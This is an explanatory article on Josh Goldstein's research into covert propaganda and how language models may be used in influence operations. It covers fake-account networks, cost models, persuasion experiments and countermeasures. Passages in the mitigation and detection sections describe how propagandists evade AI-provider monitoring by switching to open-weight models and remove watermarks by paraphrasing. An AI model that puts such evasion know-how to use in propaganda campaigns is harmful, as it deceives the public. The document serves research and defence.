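# Josh A. Goldstein on generative AI and automated influence operations

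## Goldstein's research on covert propaganda before language models

Josh A. Goldstein is an international relations scholar who studies how governments and other actors spread propaganda online while hiding their part in it, and how new technology might help them. He is a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre in Washington, where he works on the CyberAI Project, according to CSET's staff page, *Josh A. Goldstein*. Much of his recent work concerns language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can write new text on request. Before that, he spent several years examining fake accounts that people ran by hand.

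Goldstein earned a degree in government at Harvard and then a doctorate in international relations at Oxford, with a 2021 thesis titled *Foreign Influence Operations in the Cyber Age*. Stanford FSI, which helped host the Stanford Internet Observatory, dates his two fellowships there to 2020–2021 and 2021–2022. The observatory, open from 2019 to 2024, studied the abuse of social media, and its researchers worked with Twitter on some of the networks that Twitter removed. Goldstein moved from the observatory to CSET.

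### How influence operations worked

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), a later report on AI and propaganda, defines an influence operation as any covert or deceptive attempt to sway what a target audience thinks. The definition does not depend on whether the message is true or who sends it. It covers an army unit that posts accurate news through invented civilians, but not a foreign ministry that lies under its own name. Propaganda is the wider term for information designed to shape perceptions to further an actor's interest, whether openly or covertly.

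Some operations aim to stir up people who already hold a belief, and others aim only to distract, so an operation need not persuade anyone. If an embarrassing story is spreading, an operator can post rival theories and irrelevant material until readers stop paying attention to the story, even if they believe none of what replaced it.

Before language models, covert propaganda required staff to invent personas with biographies, set up websites that posed as independent news outlets, and use groups of fake accounts to make posts look popular. Employees of Russia's Internet Research Agency, a nominally private company run by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists, and sent direct messages to members of both groups. Writing new material for hundreds of accounts was slow, so many operators pasted the same text into one account after another.

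That shortcut often exposed them, because an investigator who found one copy could search for the rest. Smaller clues included a misused idiom, the same grammatical error in several accounts, and a backtick where a native speaker would type an apostrophe. A reverse image search could show that a profile photograph belonged to someone else.

Finding out whether a network changed anything is harder. Researchers usually count clicks, likes and shares, which Goldstein and colleagues consider poor proxies for influence. People may share a post because they already agree with it, and researchers can't tell what effect it had without a comparable group who never saw it. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study by Christopher Bail and co-authors, who compared Twitter users who had interacted with Internet Research Agency accounts in late 2017 with users who had not, and found no substantial effect on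 their political attitudes or engagement. Occasionally the effect is clear, as in 2016, when the agency used Facebook to organise both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston, neither of which would have happened otherwise. Operators also struggle to measure their results, and intelligence agencies have at times inflated them for bureaucratic gain.

Newer studies have better data but face a similar difficulty. New York University's CSMaP, on its page *Foreign Influence Campaigns*, summarises a 2026 article on 49 deceptive networks, some political and some run for money, that were active during the 2020 US elections. They reached at least 37 million Facebook users, 15% of the platform's active American adults. This figure measures exposure, but not how people responded to the posts. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix,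 2026) describes another approach, in which Clemson University researchers followed fabricated stories about Ukraine's president from a Russian campaign, Storm-1516, through social media and into Google searches. Searches reflect what people are curious about, so the method is better suited to campaigns that aim to change the topic of conversation than to those that aim to change beliefs.

### The Thai army network and the takedowns of 2018 to 2020

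One of Goldstein's first investigations at Stanford examined an operation that hardly anyone noticed. In October 2020 Twitter removed 926 accounts and, according to Citizen Lab's *How Thai Authorities Use Online Doxxing to Suppress Dissent* (2025), attributed them with high confidence to the Royal Thai Army. Goldstein, Sinpeng and colleagues analysed the network for the observatory in *Cheerleading Without Fans* (2020). The accounts had posted 21,385 tweets, according to the Thai news site Prachatai English, praising the army and the government and attacking opposition parties, above all Future Forward and Move Forward. Their operators had opened most of the accounts between December 2019 and January 2020. The accounts were most active in February 2020, when an army officer carried out a mass shooting in Korat and Future Forward was dissolved.

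The operators put in little effort. Most accounts had blank biographies and stolen profile pictures, and 471 of the 926 never tweeted, according to Fulcrum's *We Are Independent Trolls*. The accounts that did tweet averaged 2.47 followers, and the most popular had 66, according to the Bangkok Post's *Twitter takes down Thai army IO network*. Each tweet drew an average of 0.26 engagements (likes, comments, retweets and quote tweets).

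These figures are good evidence that the network failed to win an audience. Citizen Lab also counts intimidation among the aims of such operations in Thailand, and the figures are weaker evidence about that, because a hostile reply can reach its target even if the sender has no followers. The network may also have been a small part of such activity in Thailand. Fulcrum mentions an estimate of up to 17,562 inauthentic Twitter accounts during the 2020 protests. The army accused Twitter of unfairly linking it to information operations. In a separate lawsuit that three activists filed in 2021, the army told the court that documents ordering such operations against dissenters were fake. The court decided they were real, according to the Bangkok Post's *Court lifts veil on army's IO ops* (2025). The ruling does not establish who ran the 926 accounts, but it makes a general denial by the army harder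 to believe.

In *How disinformation evolved in 2020*, Goldstein and Shelby Grossman (2021) reviewed Facebook's and Twitter's public announcements of influence operation takedowns to see whether operators were changing their methods. They counted 147 takedowns between 2018 and 2020. Over that time, the platforms more often named a specific government, company or group as responsible, rather than just a country. They did so in about 47% of cases in 2018, 62% in 2019 and 76% in 2020.

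The platforms attributed at least 15 of the 2020 operations to private firms, mostly in marketing or public relations. Hiring a firm adds a party who might reveal the operation, but it also makes the client harder to trace, since a platform can often identify the firm without finding evidence of who paid it. The client also risks that the firm will produce impressive metrics without influencing anyone. Goldstein and Grossman describe a network linked to a Saudi digital marketing firm whose accounts tweeted long strings of hashtags, some attacking Qatar and others advertising the firm's pest-control client. They suspect that the firm wanted to make the hashtags trend, which might have impressed the client without getting any real person to use them.

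Operators also adapted to investigators' methods. Researchers had been looking up suspicious Twitter accounts on archiving sites, where old posts revealed earlier identities. In 2020 several operators began to change an account's handle as well as its displayed name, which kept the followers but meant that searching an archive for the new handle didn't bring up the old posts. Individuals linked to the Saudi government ran accounts that posed as an interim government of Qatar and as dissident Qatari royals, and used them to spread rumours of a coup. Three of these accounts had more than 100,000 followers, although they had only recently taken on those identities.

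Much of what the networks posted, such as partisan opinion and cartoons mocking a rival state, was neither true nor demonstrably false. Fact-checking does little against such material, which is one reason to define an operation by its deception about the source.

Goldstein and Grossman described the limits of the count of 147. It covers only operations that two platforms found and chose to announce, and it could count a network twice if the network regrew after a removal. It is a better record of enforcement than of how much propaganda existed. They left open how large the threat was, and added that merely believing such operations succeed may lead people to trust the wider information environment less.

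Takedown data also provide little information about the audience. Goldstein studied the audience in a survey with Grossman and the economist Meredith Startz, published in the *Journal of Politics* as *Belief in COVID-19 Misinformation in Nigeria*. Early in the pandemic, they returned to a sample of urban, middle-class Nigerians that had been drawn before it began. Many did not use the internet, whereas most earlier evidence came from frequent internet users in rich Western countries. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance. Opposition supporters and social media users were more likely to believe misinformation directed against the government, but not other false claims about COVID-19. The researchers were surprised to find that overall belief in misinformation had no relationship with willingness to be vaccinated several weeks later. Men were both more likely to believe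 false claims and more willing to take a vaccine. These findings are correlations from one segment of one country, so they cannot show that misinformation is harmless, but they are a reason not to assume that a person who believes a false claim will act on it.

### A thousand salespeople who did not exist

One change that Goldstein and Grossman recorded in 2020 was the arrival of AI-generated profile pictures, which appeared in at least seven of that year's takedowns. The pictures came from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN pairs a neural network that produces images with another that classifies each image as real or generated. Training adjusts the first network until the second has trouble telling generated images from real photographs. The first can then produce a photorealistic portrait of a person who has never existed. Reverse image search doesn't expose such a face because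 there is no original to find. By 2020, making one required no expertise, and websites let customers choose the face's age, sex, ethnicity and emotion.

On 13 December 2021 Renée DiResta, Goldstein's colleague at the observatory and his most frequent co-author, received a message from a LinkedIn account that used one of these faces. The account, in the name of Keenan Ramsey, supposedly a sales representative at the communications company RingCentral, mentioned a group that they both belonged to and pitched the company's product. The portrait had an earring on only one ear and hair that dissolved into the background. DiResta at first suspected an attempt to extract sensitive information, according to NPR's story on the case, carried by Michigan Public (2022). Then a second supposed RingCentral employee sent her the same message, with the same emojis.

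In *This salesperson does not exist*, Goldstein and DiResta (2022) describe how they traced the rest. They opened RingCentral's staff list on LinkedIn and found dozens of similar profiles in sales roles. Unmodified portraits from StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, always have the eyes in the same position, so they line up when overlaid, unlike ordinary photographs. The researchers then used LinkedIn's "People Also Viewed" panel to find similar profiles at other companies, and searched those companies' staff lists too. They also searched Google for firms that advertised AI-generated LinkedIn personas, and looked for more profiles starting from those firms' listed employees.

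They stopped at 1,003 profiles, though they were still finding more. To check their own judgment, they gave 975 of the profile pictures to Sensity, a company with a detection model. The other 28 accounts had disappeared before they could archive them. The model estimated a probability above 90% that the picture came from a GAN for 968 of the 975 pictures, and above 99.9% for 900.

The profiles named at least 63 current employers when LinkedIn removed them, including RingCentral, HighRadius and Corrisoft. Counting past jobs, they claimed ties to 594 companies, including apparently invented jobs at AT&T and Coca-Cola. They also claimed ties to more than 250 universities, and 53 profiles listed New York University. The accounts joined groups and gave more than 83,000 likes, presumably to be seen and to look human.

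The fake accounts were used for lead generation, which means finding potential customers. NPR (2022) reported that the fake persona sent the opening message and a real salesperson then contacted anyone who showed interest. In DiResta's case, a real RingCentral employee followed up on the message from "colleague" Ramsey. Where a platform limits how many messages one account may send, or charges for writing to strangers, extra personas let a small sales team reach more people. At least some of the accounts came from outside contractors, and one firm's website offered leads through "AI-generated avatars". As with hired propagandists, using contractors gives a company deniability, because it can say that it did not know what they were doing. Goldstein and DiResta could not establish whether RingCentral knew. The company told the NPR journalist Shannon Bond that it had no record of employees by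 those names, and New York University had no record of a graduate called Keenan Ramsey.

LinkedIn removed almost all of the accounts after the researchers shared their findings. The researchers also asked LinkedIn to write an explicit policy on AI-generated portraits and to run detection software on profile pictures, with a person checking whatever the software flagged. Their last proposal was that LinkedIn offer to notify companies when a new account listed them as an employer, and give them a way to verify the claim. This proposal has held up best because it does not depend on spotting a fake face, which the researchers expected people would soon be unable to do by eye.

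The study is strong evidence that these fake profiles exist but weak evidence of how common they are. Goldstein and DiResta searched by eye, which misses convincing fakes, so 1,003 is a minimum. Nobody can repeat the search because profiles have since been removed. They also didn't test whether fake salespeople sell more than real ones. They did establish that methods familiar from state propaganda had become cheap enough for routine sales work.

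### Full-spectrum propaganda

Each of these investigations looked only at fake accounts on a social platform. States also own broadcasters and employ diplomats who post under their own names, and Goldstein and DiResta came to think that studying these channels separately missed how states use them together. They had written in *Foreign Policy* about Russia's use of fake domains, media outlets and influencers, in an article CSET summarised in *Russia's Global Information Operations Have Grown Up* (2024). They treated the subject more fully in "Full-Spectrum Propaganda in the Social Media Era", published in the journal *Security Studies* in 2025.

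According to the abstract published by CSET, the article sorts propaganda channels by whether they are overt or covert and whether they are broadcast or social. A state television station is overt and broadcast, while a diplomat's social media account is overt and social. A news site that conceals its sponsor would count as covert and broadcast, and a network of invented personas is covert and social. Goldstein and DiResta use leaked documents to work out why a state might prefer one channel to another. They distinguish integrated campaigns, in which the channels cite each other, from parallel campaigns, in which a state runs several channels at once without connecting them. Their case studies are the Chinese Communist Party and RIA FAN, a Russian state-backed news outlet.

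*Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained*, an interview with Georgetown's McCourt School, describes two tactics that researchers can see only by looking at more than one channel. In inauthentic amplification, fake accounts like and share material from openly state-run media so that ordinary users overestimate how many people agree with it. In deceptive sourcing, a broadcaster cites a source that its own side invented. For example, Russian state-linked outlets supported their stories with embedded tweets from supposed journalists whom Russian troll factories had created. An investigator who studied only the tweets might dismiss them for having few readers, as one might with the Thai accounts. But a persona with no followers is still useful if a news site with a real audience quotes it, which is another reason not to judge an account by its engagement count.

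The framework also helps explain why removals rarely end a campaign. Operators who lose their accounts on one platform rebuild on another that is unwilling or unable to look for them, often a niche site, an encrypted app or a federated network (a set of independently run servers with no central moderator). Goldstein and DiResta call this regulatory arbitrage, by analogy with companies that move to where the rules are loosest. Goldstein had seen it in 2020, when Facebook and Twitter suspended fake news outlets whose linked Telegram channels carried on as before. The operator still loses followers and time in a takedown, and Goldstein considers the platforms' work critical. He advises policymakers to fit the response to each channel and to support research by companies, universities and independent investigators, who together can follow a campaign as it moves.

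That capacity has shrunk in the United States. The State Department has dismantled its Global Engagement Center. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) used X's removal of a network of Chinese bots to point out how much of the country's counter-disinformation infrastructure was gone.

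## The 2023 report on language models and influence operations

While he was still at Stanford, Goldstein began to study how software that could write would affect influence operations. The main result was *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, which he published with five co-authors in January 2023. It came out of a yearlong collaboration between the Stanford Internet Observatory, CSET and OpenAI. Renée DiResta worked on it for the observatory, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova for CSET, and Girish Sastry and Matthew Gentzel for OpenAI.

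In October 2021 the group held a two-day workshop with 30 experts on disinformation and machine learning, who received a white paper to discuss. Goldstein and colleagues took many ideas from the workshop but did not present the report as a consensus of the attendees. They limited the report to text because disinformation researchers had already paid more attention to fake images and video, text seemed especially hard to recognise as machine-made, and access to language models was spreading fast.

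The authors called the task inherently speculative and said that none of the futures they described was inevitable. They also disclosed that they did not represent many of the communities that influence operations might affect, and that several of them worked directly for AI developers. This conflict of interest could matter most in the choice of remedies, since OpenAI would lose customers under some of them. The authors did consider those remedies, and wrote that the most reliable safeguard would be not to build large language models at all, though they thought it extremely unlikely that developers would stop.

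### What the authors expected to change

Goldstein and colleagues organised their forecast with a scheme by the disinformation researcher Camille François, which separates who runs a campaign (actors), how they run it (behaviors) and what they spread (content).

Goldstein and his co-authors expected cheaper writing to bring in actors who could not previously afford a campaign. In 2019 the state of Idaho asked for public comments on a change to Medicaid, its health programme for people on low incomes. A Harvard medical student submitted comments written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and volunteers later could not tell them from comments written by people. The authors reasoned that if one student could do this, political actors could too. They also expected hired propaganda firms to gain, partly because a marketing company has legitimate uses for a language model and would probably get access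 to one.

Goldstein and his co-authors expected language models to change the behavior of influence operations by making old tactics cheaper and some new ones possible. A propagandist who wants a website to show each group of readers its own version of an article must normally pay someone to write every version. A model could write one for each combination of reader characteristics, or argue with each reader in a private chat. The benefit was uncertain because nobody knew how much more persuasive a tailored message would be.

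Language models could help operators avoid the mistakes in content that had exposed them. Russian military intelligence ran a news site called Inside Syria Media Center under the names of invented journalists. The site was exposed after these journalists began to plagiarise each other and an editor who had received one of their articles asked about it. With a language model, the operators could have generated a new article in seconds. Goldstein, Chao and Grossman (2024) later examined whether such articles would convince anyone in *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* and found GPT-3's articles nearly as persuasive as real propaganda.

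The authors had high confidence that language models would be useful to propagandists, but much less confidence about how propagandists would use them. Goldstein told CyberScoop that it was critical to avoid "threat inflation", since an operation that uses a language model will not automatically have a big effect. The report lists five unknowns:

- which abilities useful for influence would emerge as a by-product of ordinary AI research
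- whether a model adapted for propaganda would work better than a general one
- how much governments, companies and propagandists would invest in models
- whether governments or industries would adopt norms against using models for propaganda
- when the public would get easy tools for generating text

Goldstein and his coauthors included easy-to-use tools because they thought operators might never have used AI-generated faces so widely without the websites that supplied them. By about the time the report appeared, ChatGPT had become such a tool for text. More than 100 million people used it in its first two months, as Goldstein and Sastry (2023) noted in *The Coming Age of AI-Powered Propaganda*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay published that April.

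The essay made the argument more firmly and for a wider audience. Goldstein and Sastry found it hard to imagine that propagandists would not use the new tools. They warned that models could change what people believe and reduce trust in the information people use to make decisions.

### When a language model saves money

The forecast that more actors would take up propaganda depends on cost, so Goldstein and colleagues worked out when a model would be cheaper than a human writer. Suppose that a propagandist needs *n* posts. Staff earn an hourly wage *w*, and each can write L_h posts an hour. One post then costs w/L_h, and the whole campaign costs:

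nw/L_h

With a language model, staff review drafts instead of writing posts. Each person can review L_r drafts an hour, each draft costs *c* to generate, and a share *p* of the drafts is good enough to use. To get *n* usable posts, the propagandist needs n/p drafts on average. Each one costs w/L_r to review and *c* to generate, so the campaign costs:

(n/p)(w/L_r + c)

If the propagandist uses a public model, or reuses one for many campaigns, *c* is tiny compared with wages. Ignoring it, the model is cheaper when w/(pL_r) is less than w/L_h. The wage cancels, which leaves:

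L_r/L_h > 1/p

A person must be able to review enough drafts to find a usable one in less time than it would take to write a post.

As an example with invented figures, suppose staff earn $6 an hour and can write 10 posts or review 60 drafts in that time. A draft costs one cent to generate, and a quarter of drafts are usable. Writing 1,000 posts by hand costs $600. With the model, the propagandist needs 4,000 drafts, which cost 11 cents each to generate and review, or $440 in total. The ratio of reviewing speed to writing speed is 6, and 1/p is 4, so the condition holds. If only 15% of drafts were usable, 1/p would rise to about 6.7 and using the model would cost about $733, more than writing by hand.

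Musser (2023) put real estimates into a similar calculation in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. He took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour from reporting on Russian troll farms. He assumed, based on studies of programmers who used AI assistants, that staff could review drafts two to ten times as fast as they could write posts. He drew 10,000 random combinations from these ranges. On average, a model became worth using once 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. If 75% were usable, a propagandist who posted ten million tweets would save about $3 million, or roughly two-thirds of the cost of writing them. The interval for that saving is $430,000 to $9.4 million.

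Musser also asked whether AI companies could deter propagandists by monitoring how customers use their models and closing suspicious accounts. He assumed that each closure would take up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time. If the propagandist's only alternative were writing by hand, a company would need about a 4% chance of detecting misuse with each draft to make a fairly reliable model not worth using. Monitoring could then raise the cost of a ten-million-tweet campaign by as much as $3.5 million, depending on how good the model was. But if the propagandist could download another model that was 90% as reliable, monitoring could add less than $250,000, because beyond that point the propagandist would switch models and review a few more bad drafts.

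Musser found little reason for a government to train its own propaganda model in secret. If training cost $4.6 million and adapting an open model cost $600, training would pay off only after about 410 million posts. One study estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year, but many separate officials write them, so no single office would recover the cost.

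These figures cover only the cost of writing. Maintaining a network of fake accounts can cost more, and a language model may be useful for its fluency even if it saves no money. Musser also doubted that propagandists always choose the cheapest method. A department whose budget depends on the size of its staff has little reason to automate, and deepfakes remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed. But the 25% threshold was low even for 2023, and models have become much more reliable since. As fewer drafts need checking, costs approach those of full automation. Musser put those at no more than about two cents a post, compared with an average of 44 cents for a post written by hand.

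### Four places to intervene

To use a language model in a campaign, a propagandist needs a capable model, access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that the text can influence. Goldstein and colleagues matched these needs with four stages at which to intervene: model construction, model access, content dissemination and belief formation. They judged each measure by its technical feasibility, social feasibility, downside risk and likely impact on influence operations. A measure is technically feasible if someone knows how to carry it out, and socially feasible if the institutions involved have the incentives and legal power to do so, ideally without waiting for others. Downside risk is the harm that the measure might cause.

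At the construction stage, developers could try to make a model's output detectable. Meta researchers had shown they could recognise images from a model even if only 1% of its training images contained imperceptible alterations, which they called radioactive data. It is unclear whether this would work for text, because a short post has far less room for a hidden pattern than an image. Every major developer would also have to take part, or propagandists would choose a model trained without radioactive data. A government or company could avoid the need for developers' cooperation by scattering radioactive text across the internet for them all to collect, but the authors had strong ethical concerns about anyone secretly altering the internet on that scale.

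Developers could also train models to stick to the facts, which is technically more promising. But many influence operations rely on true or unfalsifiable material, and a model that rarely made false claims might produce more persuasive propaganda.

Companies were already restricting access to their models in 2023. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can screen users, limit how much they generate and refuse certain requests. These restrictions are technically simple, but each company has a commercial reason to be less strict than its rivals, and strict rules could concentrate power in a few firms. Restrictions also have little effect if an equally good model is free to download.

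At the dissemination stage, a platform could require proof of personhood, such as a live video or a test that is hard for software to pass. A platform can impose this requirement alone, and doing so would disrupt accounts that automatically post a model's output. It would not stop a person from pasting in generated text, and a well-funded operation can cheaply hire people to pass the checks. Strict requirements would threaten anonymous speech. An account that passed might also seem more credible, helping any propagandist behind it.

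Provenance standards record where content came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations, had proposed a standard that attaches a file's origin and edits to it, with a cryptographic signature so that others can check the record. The standard is weaker for text from language models, because the record stays with the file when people copy the text elsewhere. Tracking raw text might require changes to the basic protocols of the web, and a record that named the author would endanger privacy.

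Media literacy campaigns, which address the belief formation stage, need no new technology, and any school or charity can run one. Some evidence suggests they help people tell real news from false. However, many courses teach people to look for repetition and a lack of personal detail, which a language model can avoid. Warning people that any account might be a bot could also give them an excuse to dismiss anyone who disagrees with them.

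None of the measures did well on all four criteria, so Goldstein and his co-authors concluded that there was no silver bullet. The measures that one institution could adopt alone were mostly easy to evade, and those that might have a large effect required cooperation among many competitors or major changes to the internet. A determined state could build its own model regardless of what others agreed to do.

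Goldstein and his co-authors asked for cooperation partly because no single institution sees a whole operation. A social media company sees suspicious accounts but can't tell which model, if any, wrote their posts, while an AI company has records of what its users generated but doesn't know where they posted it. If the two compared records, they might trace a large batch of posts to one customer and then find that customer's accounts on other platforms. In the United States, Goldstein and his co-authors found that the response was split among companies, academics and government agencies, with no single agency clearly in charge.

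### Finding language models in campaigns

Researchers also needed a way to check whether the forecast was coming true. In *Finding Language Models in Influence Operations*, an article for the national security site Lawfare, Goldstein and his CSET colleague Andrew Lohn (2023) compared five ways to discover that a campaign used a language model.

The simplest way to detect automated influence operations is to look for operators' mistakes. In April 2023 an anonymous researcher found thousands of Twitter accounts that had posted a standard ChatGPT refusal, an apology for being unable to generate offensive content. Evidently nobody had read the model's output before it was posted. Careful operators filter out such messages, so this method mostly finds careless ones.

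Software can also look for statistical patterns in text, but it makes errors, and students have been falsely accused of cheating as a result. A watermark would be more reliable. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing among likely next words, and its provider can steer those choices into a hidden pattern without noticeably changing the meaning. The provider could give each suspicious customer a different pattern. But a propagandist can remove the watermark by having another model paraphrase the text.

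The other methods look beyond the text. Journalists can take jobs at troll farms or interview people who work there. Such interviews can also provide evidence that an operation does not use AI, which is hard to establish from its posts, though firms may exaggerate their use of AI to impress clients. Leaked documents can serve a similar purpose, as when researchers at Vanderbilt University used nearly 400 pages to study GoLaxy, a company with ties to the Chinese government. AI companies can search their own records for text from campaigns that platforms have removed. Finally, intelligence agencies can break into propagandists' systems. Government investigators have since exposed at least one AI-enabled operation, a Russian bot farm that CSIS, a Washington think tank, described in *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?*

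Goldstein and Lohn warned researchers not to draw general conclusions from the campaigns that become public. Poorly run operations are easier to catch, and governments may be most willing to reveal an adversary's operation during a crisis. An automated campaign may also employ fewer people, so there are fewer who might talk to a journalist.

### The measures by 2026

Restrictions on access have become much less effective. In September 2022 the largest private models were two to three times the size of the largest open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are only months behind the strongest closed ones. By Musser's reasoning, a propagandist who loses an account with an AI company now gives up little by switching to an open-weight model. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so voluntary rules among American companies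 do not cover them.

AI companies have started monitoring for influence operations, and OpenAI publishes reports on those it has removed from its services. These reports give researchers evidence they did not have in 2023. They probably cover a small part of all such operations, since Goldstein and Lohn expected operators to move to open models or to companies that do not monitor for them.

Provenance marking has advanced further for images than for text. OpenAI, for example, attaches C2PA records to images that ChatGPT generates. Text that someone copies into a post still carries no such record, so C2PA does little about the generated text that the 2023 report examined.

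The cooperation the authors wanted has become harder to organise now that the Stanford Internet Observatory and the Global Engagement Center are gone. The US response to foreign propaganda has been faltering, according to The Diplomat's *AI Propaganda and the China-US Race for Influence* (2025). A November 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article reached a similar conclusion, according to Detector Media's summary, *Artificial intelligence is intensifying the disinformation war*. AI companies can still search their own records, but they have fewer outside partners to help match what they find to social media accounts.

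## Measuring the threat in 2024: persuasion and the likelihood of misuse

The 2023 report predicted that propagandists would find language models useful, but it did not test how readers would respond to the models' writing. Goldstein had begun testing this in December 2021 with a survey of Americans, working with Jason Chao, Shelby Grossman and Alex Stamos of the Stanford Internet Observatory and Michael Tomz, a Stanford political scientist. They published the results in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2024 as *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* As far as they knew, nobody had yet compared the persuasiveness of AI-generated propaganda with that of propaganda from real campaigns.

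### The experiment

The researchers started with six articles, each 151 to 308 words long, that journalists or other researchers had linked to covert campaigns from Russia or Iran. They summarised each article's main point in a one-sentence thesis. One thesis was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border, and another was that most US drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Several of the theses were false or debatable.

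They then used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to write new articles on the same topics. Each prompt contained one or two sentences from the original article that made its main point, along with three propaganda articles on unrelated topics to guide the style and structure. The researchers collected three articles per topic, 18 in all, and discarded outputs only if they were too short or too long. They tested whole articles because this was harder than writing tweets, since language models usually did worse on longer texts.

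The survey company Lucid recruited the respondents, using quotas to make the sample resemble the US adult population. After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or finished in under three minutes, 8,221 remained. Each respondent rated four of the theses without reading anything about them, which provided the control data. They then read an article on each of the other two topics and rated those theses. The main outcome was the share of respondents who agreed or strongly agreed with a thesis. The researchers had preregistered the study. After the survey, they told respondents that the articles came from propaganda sources and might contain false information.

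| What respondents read | Share who agreed with the thesis |
|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| All GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles that made the intended claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from edited prompts | 46.4% |
| Best GPT-3 article on each topic, from edited prompts | 52.7% |

The original propaganda raised agreement by 23 percentage points, and GPT-3's articles raised it by 19.1, or 83% as much. A few weak articles caused much of the gap, including two about the border wall and one about Syrian oil that did significantly worse than the originals. Two of the 18 GPT-3 articles never made the intended claim. After a person removed them, the difference from the originals was no longer statistically significant.

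The researchers also tested how much a fluent English speaker could improve GPT-3's output by editing the prompts. They replaced the extract from the original propaganda with their own clear thesis and corrected typos and grammatical errors in the example articles. These changes brought agreement to within one point of the level the original propaganda produced.

The effects were similar across demographic groups, political leanings and levels of news and social media use. Respondents also rated GPT-3's articles at least as highly as the originals for trustworthiness and writing style, though only 38.7% of respondents found the originals trustworthy.

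### What agreement can show

Tom Stafford (2024), in the newsletter *Reasonable People*, praised the study's rigour and was 90% sure that repeating it would give the same result. But he doubted that the result showed persuasion. Respondents read an article that made a claim and were immediately asked whether they agreed with the claim. A person with no strong view might reasonably say yes, having just been told it was true. The control group read nothing, so the design cannot distinguish this response from a real change of mind.

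This objection weakens the comparison between GPT-3 and human propagandists less, because respondents in both groups had just read an article, but it still affects how to interpret it. If, to take an invented figure, 15 points of each increase came from people going along with what they had read, the real effects would be 8 points for the original propaganda and about 4 for GPT-3's. GPT-3 would then be about half as persuasive, rather than 83%.

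Stafford also dismissed the 52.7% figure. The researchers had picked the best article on each topic based on respondents' answers, and dropping the worst performers always raises the average. Even if three articles were equally persuasive, one would score highest by chance. A propagandist could realistically test articles on a small audience before publishing them, but the figure probably overstates how much this would help.

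The experiment also did not test whether people would still agree a week later, keep their answer after hearing the other side, or act on it. Respondents did not have to come across the article and choose to read it. Goldstein made this last point before Stafford's review appeared. He said that realistic articles have limited impact if nobody visits the website, according to Hanks (2024) in *AI Propaganda is Dangerously Persuasive and Could Be Used in Covert Operations*.

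Goldstein and his co-authors thought their estimates might be a lower bound on how persuasive propaganda from language models could be. They expected newer models to write propaganda at least as persuasive as GPT-3's, and they noted that a propagandist could show people many articles instead of one. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of a short article or video clip can last up to a week, but that measuring the cumulative effect of repeated exposure would take an unrealistic number of respondents.

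### A Russian-backed site adopts GPT-3

Better evidence about real campaigns came from DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. The BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, had already collected its articles and noticed an abrupt change on 20 September 2023. Until then the site had copied stories almost word for word, mostly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and The Gateway Pundit, a US opinion site. Afterwards it published rewritten stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. One article included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it, and others contained notes about the slant the operators had requested, such as a cynical tone towards NATO.

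After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period beforehand. It also covered a wider range of topics, with the average article's score on the researchers' measure of topic diversity rising about 55%, from 0.29 to 0.45. The operators used AI both to score possible source articles for importance and to rewrite them. Wack and colleagues could not rule out that something else inside the operation, such as its staffing, changed at the same time.

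To find out whether quality had suffered, they showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten from before the switch and ten from after it. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' claims. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and respondents found the site equally credible. This agrees with the earlier experiment, but both have the weakness that respondents gave their opinion straight after reading.

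DC Weekly's routine articles made the site look like a working newsroom, so they may not have needed to persuade anyone. The operators used that appearance to plant more than a dozen invented stories. One claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, as did members of the US Congress. The case fits fairly well with Stafford's prediction that the harm would come less from persuasive text than from false identities, communities and narratives.

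### Persuasion by newer models

In a September 2024 policy brief, Goldstein and colleagues called for research on newer models. In the largest study since then, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from British adults. Most participants chatted with a model that was trying to change their mind, but some only read a 200-word message. In the study, the message moved average opinion by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did.

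These figures are much smaller than GPT-3's 19.1 points, but the two studies measured different things. Goldstein and his co-authors counted the people who agreed with a claim, while Hackenburg and colleagues averaged opinions across a scale. The topics also differed. Many people already have views on familiar policy questions, but few Americans would have had a firm opinion about whether Saudi Arabia had offered to pay for a border wall. People probably accept claims about obscure facts more readily.

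Conversations were 41% more persuasive than the written message with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained. This partly answers the question of whether AI persuasion lasts, though only for conversations. But PsyPost (2026) reported a study by other researchers in which interactive chats and personalised messages did no better than a single generic message.

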